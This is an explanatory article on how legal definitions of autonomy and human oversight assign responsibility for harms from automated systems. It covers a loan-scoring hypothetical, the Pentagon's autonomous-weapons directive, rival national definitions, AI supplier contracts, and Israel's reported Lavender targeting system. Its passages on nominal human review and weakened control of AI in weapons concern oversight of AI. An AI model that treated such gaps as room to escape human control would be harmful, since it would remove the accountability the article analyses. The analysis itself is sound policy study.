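# How legal definitions of autonomy shift responsibility for AI harms

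## How a definition decides who answers for harm

Legal definitions of autonomy are the passages in statutes, regulations and military directives that specify which systems count as "autonomous", "automated" or subject to "human oversight". Most law about harm developed around people, such as drivers in traffic law, doctors in medical law, and soldiers and commanders in the law of war. When software does part of the driving, diagnosing or targeting, someone has to decide who answers for the harm. Legislators and officials often make that decision when they write a definition, years before an accident leads anyone to read it closely.

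Legal definitions can affect responsibility in three ways. A scope definition determines whether a rule applies to a system. If a statute covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, a company that adds a person to the process may owe nothing under it. A role definition names the person or body who owes a duty, such as the driver, the operator, the provider or the deployer. A third kind of definition sets the standard for human supervision. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, cite a Colorado law on facial recognition as an example. When a government agency uses the technology for decisions with legal effects, a trained person with authority to change the decision must review it.

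A gap in the definition of a law's scope leaves a dangerous system under no special rule. If a law defines a role but sets no standard for supervision, it can give a person a duty they have no means of carrying out.

### The kinds of responsibility

What it costs to be the person named depends on the branch of law.

People who sue for compensation after an injury usually claim negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in the same position, and so caused the damage. A legal definition can change what position the defendant is in. Courts expect different things of drivers and passengers, so a statute that reclassifies the person behind the wheel as a passenger also changes what counts as carelessness.

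Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product, and often the importer or seller, is liable for the harm the defect causes. In many countries the claimant does not have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The defect can be in the design or the warnings as well as in a faulty part. A maker who sold a system as an aid to a human supervisor can argue that it worked as described and that the supervisor failed.

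Regulatory duties apply to a company before anyone is hurt. The company must test the system, keep records and train the staff who watch it. Regulators can enforce these duties with fines, orders or recalls, even when there is no victim. Laws differ on whether a victim can also sue over a breach.

Criminal liability means punishment by the state, so prosecutors have to meet a higher standard of proof than in civil cases and usually have to show a guilty state of mind, which may be intention, recklessness or, for some offences, serious negligence. Courts cannot convict a machine. Many countries allow them to convict companies, but it is harder to trace a fault through a large organisation than to the person who was operating the machine.

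The law of war adds two more forms of responsibility. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is criminally liable for subordinates' war crimes if the superior knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine presupposes a subordinate who commits a crime, which a weapon cannot do, and lawyers disagree about how far it extends to autonomous weapons. State responsibility does not require a guilty individual. A state is responsible for its armed forces' breaches of international law whatever weapon they used, though the right to bring a claim usually belongs to another state, not to the victims.

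### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers classify human supervision by the person's role in the machine's actions. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or watches its actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises grave actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses also train the model.

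None of these terms describes how much influence the person has. A trained supervisor on the loop, with a working stop button, may well have more than a clerk in the loop who approves a thousand items a shift. A nominal human is formally in charge of a decision but lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change it. Human involvement is meaningful when the reviewer can understand the output, has the authority and time to depart from it, and considers the case. Even a reviewer with full authority may seldom use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

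*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a test of human influence that does not depend on job titles. It treats the human as an "oracle", a term from the theory of computation for an outside source of answers that a program can consult. A consultation counts as real only if the human's answer can lead to at least two different outputs, and stopping the machine does not count as an output. The paper calls the human's role "trivial monitoring" if no consultation is real. It is "endpoint action" if there is exactly one real consultation and the human's answer is the final output, and "involved interaction" if there are several, with no limit fixed in advance.

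They illustrate these levels with a route planner. In trivial monitoring, it proposes one route, which the driver can take or ignore. In endpoint action, it offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most economical, and the driver chooses. In an involved interaction, the driver types that she wants to visit her sibling, answers a series of questions about dates and luggage, and may be advised to take the train.

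Crootof and colleagues use "human in the loop" more broadly than the definition given above, to mean any individual involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, including someone who only oversees it or who can achieve nothing. They chose this broad definition because it matches how lawmakers tend to think, but they argue that the phrase "human in the loop" is misleading.

Part of their complaint is that people are involved throughout these systems. Engineers select the training data and set the confidence thresholds, managers buy the product and order staff to use it, and inspectors examine the failures. A lawmaker who considers only the person present for the last step overlooks everyone else whom a regulation might bind.

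The other part concerns where the loop begins and ends, as an example from the legal scholar Meg Jones shows. If a lift's task is to move to the requested floor, there is no human in the loop, since lift operators have gone. If the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. The machinery is the same in both cases, so whether a lift complies with a rule requiring "a human in the loop of lift operation" depends on which description of the task the drafter had in mind.

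### What the person is there to do

Lawmakers who require a human in an automated system rarely say why, and Crootof and colleagues list nine roles they might want that person to play. In a corrective role, the person catches the machine's mistakes, adapts a general result to an unusual case, or counters a bias. In a resilience role, the person takes over or shuts everything down when the system fails. Justificatory roles exist so that someone can give reasons for a decision to the people it affects. Dignitary roles rest on the belief that people deserve to have a human decide grave matters about them. An accountability role provides someone to hold liable, and a stand-in role provides proof that someone has done something about the risks of automation. Friction roles deliberately slow a process down, "warm body" roles save jobs, and interface roles help the public use the system, as when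 a clerk types in a customer's answers and reads out the result.

One person may fill several of these roles, but the roles require different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A reviewer who justifies a decision must understand how the machine reached it, but does not need the power to change it. A reviewer who absorbs liability may only need to be present. A statute that requires a human reviewer without stating the purpose therefore allows a firm to choose the cheapest kind.

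Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused many people of fraud even when a human reviewed their cases. In cases with no human involved, its fraud-detection system, MIDAS, flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from the tax refunds and wages of those who did not reply. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 percent of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not reliably measure what the reviewers contributed. The underlying mistake is to assume that a person plus a machine will combine the strengths of both and add no new weaknesses. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

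### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names a harmful form of the accountability role, in which a human operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone folds in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator protects the machine's reputation by absorbing the blame.

Elish, an anthropologist, came to the idea through aviation. She and Tim Hwang had studied twentieth-century lawsuits over autopilots, in which one definition of the pilot's role dominated. Under a decades-old US regulation, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. Courts kept applying this definition as autopilots took over more of the flying. Her 2019 article examines two accidents, one in the air and one in a nuclear power station.

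Air France Flight 447 fell into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without airspeed data, so the Airbus returned control to the pilots and switched off the protection that normally prevents a stall, the loss of lift when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through his control stick what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors iced over.

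French investigators named the frozen sensors, the system's feedback, the training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news reports led with the pilots. One CNN story mentioned, well down, that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish finds the same pattern at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the core. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they were inferring it from a tank that stayed full. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* front page blamed the accident primarily on human error.

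Her most telling point for the law is that regulators certify an autopilot as a piece of equipment, which counts as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. On Flight 447 the problem was the handover, which certification did not cover. Because the autopilot had, by definition, not malfunctioned, only the pilot could be said to have failed.

Blame does not always fall on the operator, and Elish gives a counterexample. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong, and by the time the public heard of the accidents, fault had already been assigned after months of inquiry. Elish also states that she is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

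The distinction mattered in her main case. In April 2023, a French court cleared Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter because it found errors of "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash. In May 2026, seventeen years after the crash, the Paris appeals court reversed that judgment, held the two companies solely culpable and imposed the maximum fine of €225,000, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The crumple zone therefore did not ultimately protect the companies from legal responsibility.

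The captain fared worse in a naval case that Crootof and colleagues describe. In 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. A confusing touchscreen system had passed steering control between stations without the helmsmen noticing. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system across its destroyers. The moral crumple zone is best understood as a claim about who gets blamed first. Whether that person remains responsible depends on the legal rules and on who has the time and money to contest them.

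### One program, three refusals

In a hypothetical case, a bank buys a program that scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 and marks anyone below 60 for refusal. One applicant scores 54 because the program counted a debt she paid off last year. Without that error, she would have scored 66.

In the first arrangement, the program sends the refusal without anyone at the bank looking at her case. Only the bank can be said to have decided, through the people who bought the program and chose the cut-off. Any special rule for automated decisions clearly applies. With no employee to blame, she can complain against the bank for using the program carelessly and perhaps against the developer for a defect in it.

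Now the bank adds a clerk. The screen shows a name, a score, the word "refuse" and a button marked "approve", which confirms the recommendation. The clerk handles 300 of these in an eight-hour day, about a minute and a half each, and cannot open the file or grant a loan that the program has marked for refusal. Chiodo and colleagues would call this trivial monitoring, because the clerk can delay a refusal but cannot turn it into a loan. If the law's definition of an automated decision excludes any decision in which a human took part, the rules for automated decisions no longer cover the bank's refusals. The bank can tell the applicant that a member of staff decided, and the developer can say that its product only made a recommendation. If the exclusion requires meaningful human involvement, the rules still apply as they did in the first arrangement, because the clerk's involvement is only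 nominal.

In the third arrangement, a loan officer opens the file, notices the debt, telephones the applicant for proof that she has paid it, and can approve the loan despite the score. If the officer still refuses her, a human has decided under either definition, and it is fair to ask whether the officer took reasonable care. As the officer's employer, the bank will normally answer for any negligence by the officer. The developer is further removed from the refusal than before, because a competent person reviewed the case after its error. Chiodo and colleagues make the general point that each real consultation adds another way the process can go, which makes the outcome harder to predict and, afterwards, to explain.

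The software is the same in all three cases. The two scope definitions agree on the unattended program and the officer, and differ only on the clerk, who is also by far the cheapest human a bank can add. Crootof and colleagues conclude more generally that as long as liability falls on whoever was involved at the moment of decision, designers have a reason to put someone there, whether or not that person can affect the result.

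A legislator can remove much of that reason with a role definition. If the statute makes the bank answerable for every refusal, however it was reached, the bank gains nothing in court by pointing to the clerk.

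## Autonomous weapons: the Pentagon directive and rival definitions

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is an internal order, the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. (The Trump administration also calls the department the Department of War.) Like the rule in the bank example, the directive has a threshold, which determines whether a weapon needs special approval. It covers weapons that apply force of any kind, lethal or not. It excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed drones, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and anything that is not itself a weapon system. The last exclusion matters for software that only recommends targets.

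### Capability and intent

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group of objects for attack. The category includes operator-supervised weapons, which a human on the loop can stop before they do unacceptable damage.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The operator only has to choose the targets. The system may find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones chosen, time the firing and steer itself to the target.

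Homing missiles are hard to classify because some of them start searching for their target only after launch. The Department of Defense counts these as semi-autonomous if the crew relies on tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that the missile's seeker will detect only the chosen targets when it switches on. The missile's legal category therefore depends partly on how people fire it.

A "specific target group" is a discrete set of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of ships. A type of target does not qualify, so an operator who tells a weapon to destroy any tank of a certain model has left the choice of targets to the weapon.

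The first of the two main definitions depends on what the weapon can do, and the second on what someone intends it to do. A drone that can choose its own targets, but that the army means to use only against targets a soldier has picked, fits both. Paragraph 1.2.d settles the overlap in favour of intent by exempting a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review if it has no mode of operation in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system".

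There is a practical case for this choice. Many guided weapons already carry sensors and software that could pick out a target, so a test based on capability alone might require the Pentagon's most senior officials to review much of the arsenal. Engineers would also find it hard to prove that a weapon could never select a target under any settings. The objection is that the people who want the weapon also declare how it is intended to be used.

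### Two rounds of approval and the exemptions

An autonomous weapon that fits no exemption needs approval before formal development and again before the armed forces can field it. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

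In the first round, officials examine the weapon's design and the plans for it. The weapon must be able to keep its attacks within the time and area that its commander intends, and must stop or request further input if it cannot. The design and the plan for using it must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second round, the officials require trained operators, an interface those operators can understand, a completed legal review, evidence from realistic tests, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves. The review must start again if the algorithms, mission, surroundings or intended targets change substantially. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the whole process.

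Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four classes of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only objects as targets, not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by attacking only objects;
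- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The second class covers weapons that navies have used for decades, such as the Phalanx gun, which can detect and shoot at an incoming missile faster than a sailor could authorise each shot. A supervised gun that selected people as targets would need both approvals.

An exempt weapon still has to pass testing and a legal review, and department guidance must require officials to document why it is exempt. The directive also forbids the heads of the combatant commands, who run operations, from using or modifying an exempt weapon outside its exemption without fresh approval. The declared intent therefore still partly limits how the weapon can be used after it is bought. But the service developing the weapon makes the first judgement about whether it needs senior review, and a working group of officials advises on that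 question only when the service asks.

Very little is known about how the review has worked. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo it. The outlet inferred that either no proposed weapon had combined the features that trigger a review or officials had granted waivers. There would also be no review on record if a service had classified a capable weapon as semi-autonomous. Four years later the department refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the threshold stops dangerous designs or programme managers plan weapons to stay below it.

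### The Altius drone

In a July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan pointed out that some weapons able to act autonomously are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. His main example is the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril. Linked by Anduril's Lattice software, they can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups under one operator. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", which in the Pentagon's terms would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that once the drone finds a possible target, the operator decides whether to attack. That puts the operator in the loop and makes the drone, as used, semi-autonomous.

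If that account is right, the weapon's category depends on a setting and a standing instruction. An order could quickly change both, although a new autonomous mode would formally need senior approval first. Carmakers face a comparable choice when they classify a driving system by its design intent.

This makes the facts hard to establish after an attack. Tan cites the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that, according to a 2021 UN report, was used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. Investigators can learn from wreckage what a drone was capable of, but they need mission records to determine who or what chose the target.

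### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires every weapon it covers, exempt or not, to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines about fifteen other terms but not this one, and Tan reports that the omission was deliberate. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of judgement varies with the environment in which a weapon operates.

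That reasoning has some merit. A gun defending a ship in open sea from missiles has seconds to act and few bystanders to hit, while a drone over a town has more time and more bystanders near its target. A single rule, such as requiring a person to approve every shot, would be too strict for the gun and might be too lax for the drone if its operator had to approve hundreds of shots an hour. The phrase also refers to judgement over the use of force, so a commander can arguably exercise that judgement hours earlier, by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that nobody will supervise.

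The directive's standard varies with context, and the officials who approve a weapon decide how to apply it. The directive sets no minimum time or information for a decision and no limit on how many attacks one person may oversee, although these factors determine whether human involvement is meaningful or nominal. An investigator trying to show that an operator could not exercise enough judgement would therefore have no benchmark to compare against.

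The directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials have described it that way. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase appeared nowhere in department policy, and the 2023 text does not use it either. Yet in 2026 a defence official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Lawfare describes the opposite error, common even inside the department, of reading the directive as a ban on certain weapons.

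Paragraph 1.2.b requires individuals who authorise the use of these weapons, direct their use or operate them to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. It defines three roles but does not divide the duty between them. If a general approves a mission, a captain launches the drone and a sergeant watches the screen, all three owe appropriate care. If the drone then hits the wrong vehicle, the paragraph does not specify how much care each of them owed, including the sergeant, who was closest to the event.

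The Department of Defense's definition of a system failure helps the sergeant because it lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the possible causes, alongside software errors and jamming. Elish complained that the autopilot on Flight 447 had by definition worked correctly when it handed over to a confused crew. An investigator applying the directive could trace a weapon system's failure to a confusing handover and would not have to treat it as the operator's fault alone.

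### What a directive can do for accountability

The Pentagon's internal directive binds the department's own offices, the armed services and the combatant commands. American military law punishes disobedience of orders and dereliction of duty, so a written limit on how a weapon may operate can support a charge against an officer who ignored it. The directive also requires the services to certify that operators understand a system's capabilities. A commander whose staff had been certified would find it harder to claim not to know how the weapon behaves.

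The directive offers almost nothing to someone injured by the weapon. American courts do not usually treat internal military policy as a source of rights for outsiders, and other rules tend to end such cases long before that question arises. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States and companies involved in building Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both, reasoning that Congress has not permitted suits over the combat activities of American forces in time of war, and the system's degree of autonomy did not affect the result.

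The department cannot change the law of war by issuing a directive. A commander can comply fully with the directive and still commit a war crime, and the weapon's category does not change the responsibility of the United States as a state. The directive is easy to change. The deputy secretary who signs it can waive its approval rules, and a successor can rewrite its definitions without a vote in Congress.

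### A swarm and a scattered formation

Tan offers a case that tests the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Aerial reconnaissance detects a particular formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it. At launch this looks like a semi-autonomous attack, because a human has selected a specific target group. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. May the drones search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation?

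The answer depends on what made the tanks a group. If the group was these twelve particular vehicles, it still exists, and the swarm may pursue them provided it can tell them from other tanks nearby, which a drone that recognises tanks by shape would struggle to do. If the group was the formation, it no longer exists, and a swarm that attacks whatever tanks it finds is working from a type of target, which the directive expressly excludes from the meaning of a specific target group. On that view, the drones have begun to select their own targets, and the weapon has become autonomous in flight with no change to its hardware or software.

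Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must end the attack or get more input from an operator. A swarm that sends back pictures and waits for a new decision stays semi-autonomous. If the enemy is jamming its radio link, it can comply only by breaking off the attack, though commanders may have bought it because it keeps working under jamming. The limits also depend on what the commander intended. If the intention was to "destroy the tanks in this valley", the swarm can stay within it by attacking any tank there.

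Suppose the swarm destroys a vehicle that it was unlawful to attack. Tan considers it unclear whether command responsibility could reach the commander who approved the original target, because no subordinate chose that vehicle. Prosecutors might do better to accuse the commander directly of launching a weapon despite knowing that it would keep searching after the formation dispersed, but they would have to prove that knowledge. The officials who classified the swarm as semi-autonomous, perhaps years earlier, made the assumption that failed, but they took no part in the decision to attack.

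Tan proposes that the Pentagon specify how tightly a target group must be bounded. A time limit on each selection would deal with much of the problem. Investigators could also check whether a selection had expired, and a commander who let a swarm search for targets after it expired would have broken a public rule.

### British, Chinese and UN definitions

Other governments have defined autonomy so narrowly that almost no existing weapon qualifies. The British Ministry of Defence's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft described an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing its own course of action to bring about a desired state. No weapon of the time came close to understanding a commander's intent, so Britain could declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans to develop them, while it operated guns and missiles that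 the Pentagon's definition might have covered. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition as out of step with other governments' and called for a change. A second Lords committee found in 2023 that the government had no operational definition and urged it to adopt one.

China reaches a similar result with a different definition. In papers for the UN talks in 2018 and 2022, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal weapons that act without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once they have started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. On the natural reading, a weapon must have all five features to fall into this category, so a manufacturer could take a weapon out of it by fitting a working stop button. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban on such weapons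 would restrict China little.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Drafts that negotiators discussed in 2024 and 2025 describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. This is close to the Pentagon's first definition, and both depend on what the weapon can do. Although the drafts define these systems broadly, they would prohibit only those that cannot comply with the law of war. They would regulate the rest, requiring human judgement and control suited to the context.

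The table applies each definition to four weapons, including the Altius and two others from Tan's article, the Israeli Harpy and the Russian V2U. The Harpy has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U as able to select and attack targets without an operator.

| Weapon | Pentagon directive (2023) | British doctrine (2017) | China's "unacceptable" class | UN drafts (2024–25) |
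|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Autonomous | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Outside | Outside | Probably inside |
| V2U, as described by Ukraine | Autonomous | Outside | Probably outside | Inside |
| Altius, with an operator approving each attack | Semi-autonomous | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The Altius falls outside the special rules under each of these definitions because an operator approves each attack, even if the operator has only two seconds to do so. A bill in the U.S. Congress would apply the term even more widely, to weapon systems that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention or communication. Because of the word "or", the bill could cover a drone that finds targets by itself and then waits for permission to attack. Read literally, it could also cover an ordinary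 homing missile, which engages its target by itself after a human has selected it.

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2013, and Tan attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over definitions. The expert group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Because the convention operates by consensus, a single state can block an agreement, which gives governments with narrow definitions a strong bargaining position.

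### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by President Trump on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. No new version seems to have been reported by early December, although the department could have issued one without publicity.

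The memorandum does not prescribe new definitions. The update must ensure that the armed forces adopt AI in a way that respects the chain of command, and must fit the memorandum's broader policy of faster adoption. Commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for a specific set of obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, civil liberties and privacy. The passage does not cover responsibility for a mistaken attack.

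Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS he feared the department would change its policy without thinking through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried about the update because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. But he saw an opportunity for Congress to write human decision-making about force into law.

The department is reorganising to buy and use more of these weapons. A new command for drones and robotic systems is due to begin operating in October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November that Brandi Vincent obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command is to have some of the powers of a military service. If those powers include developing weapons, the same organisation could declare what a weapon is for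 and use it in battle.

### "Ultimate human responsibility"

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to put the Pentagon's standard into statute. In June 2026 it voted 18 to 9 for a draft of the annual defence bill that includes rules on autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", as well as designs and methods of use that enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

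The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft's requirements. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind how it selects targets. The draft would also write the existing senior review into law, create a register of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI or autonomy in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A Pentagon office would be responsible for testing, and the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

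The bill appears stricter than the directive, which allows an unsupervised weapon if senior officials approve it, but it still mostly lists features that a machine must have. NOTUS observed that the bill does not specify what human judgement would involve. A weapon could have a stop button and a full display while its operator had no time to use either. The requirement to keep records is the provision most likely to affect responsibility. In the swarm case, the records could show whether the drones had matched a tank to the original formation or simply found a tank.

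Parts of the committee's text derive from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which takes its definition of an autonomous weapon almost word for word from the directive. The bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" as an ability that a human has with respect to the weapon, whereas in ordinary speech responsibility means having to answer for what happened. A law could guarantee that ability without making anyone liable when a person fails to use it, or it could lead investigators to assume that whoever had the ability deserves the blame.

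None of this was law in early December. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House had passed its version of the defence bill by mid-October, while the Senate's was still the committee's draft. A later House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was an unnumbered draft on the evening of 8 December. The committee's provisions will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

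### How the definitions entered AI contracts

Pentagon contracts for general-purpose AI models now depend on how weapons policy defines its terms, even though the suppliers do not make weapons. In January 2026 the department adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the directive permits them with approval. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use therefore leaves the limits on autonomous weapons largely to the Pentagon's own rules.

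Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association. The directive has no "fully autonomous" category. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the phrase in a statement that February for weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. A drone swarm with a supervisor who can stop it would be autonomous under the directive but arguably permitted under Amodei's description. Two parties could therefore sign the same clause and disagree about whether it covers the Altius once an operator moves from approving attacks to watching them.

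The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers. A federal court in California found one version of the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, but an appeals court upheld another, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

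OpenAI reached an agreement with the department in late February and published some of the terms. Its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause may forbid very little, because the 2023 directive does not generally require human control, only that designs allow appropriate levels of human judgement. OpenAI did get the contract to cite the directive by its January 2023 date, and maintains that a later rewrite would not loosen the contract. It also points out that its models run in the cloud, which makes them unsuitable for a weapon that must work without a connection.

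In NSPM-11, the White House goes beyond contract wording and instructs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a model on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, subject to limited waivers. A supplier may still write a restriction into its terms if the Pentagon accepts it, but may not keep the technical power to enforce it. Because the supplier has less control over how the model is used, it can argue more strongly that it should not be held responsible for the result. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool on the human operator and the chain of command, and did not mention the company that built it.

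## Targeting software that recommends while a person approves

The human operator whom the defence official held responsible may not have searched for the target. Software can search phone records, intercepted messages and satellite images, and produce a ranked list of people or buildings to attack. An officer approves an entry, and an aircrew or missile unit strikes it. The software may have done most of the choosing, but nothing in this process is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon directive, because the software is not a weapon system and the missile flies to a target that a person selected.

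The UN drafts lead to the same result because they cover only systems that engage a target without human intervention. A post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also distinguishes software that proposes targets to an operator from weapons that can engage targets on their own.

There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. A rule for all software that informs an attack might cover maps and databases. A bad recommendation also hurts nobody if the reviewer rejects it, though this assumes the reviewer can tell when a recommendation is bad. SIPRI (2025), a research institute in Stockholm, compared the two technologies and found that both affect the human role in targeting decisions.

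### Lavender

The best-known example is an Israeli system described in *‘Lavender’*, a report by the journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system marked suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. They said that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, the army relied on it almost completely and it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

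According to the extract in Longreads (2024), officers approving these targets could adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why it had chosen someone or examining the raw intelligence. One source described the human as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was male. This check could catch women listed by mistake but not men, and the army reportedly knew that the system made errors in about 10 percent of cases.

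If the error rate held across the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. That is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, since Israel did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. At that rate, an officer who approved 30 names with no effective check would have about a 96 percent chance of approving at least one wrong one, assuming the errors were independent.

The Israeli military rejected the account. In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and maintained that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the military also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives.

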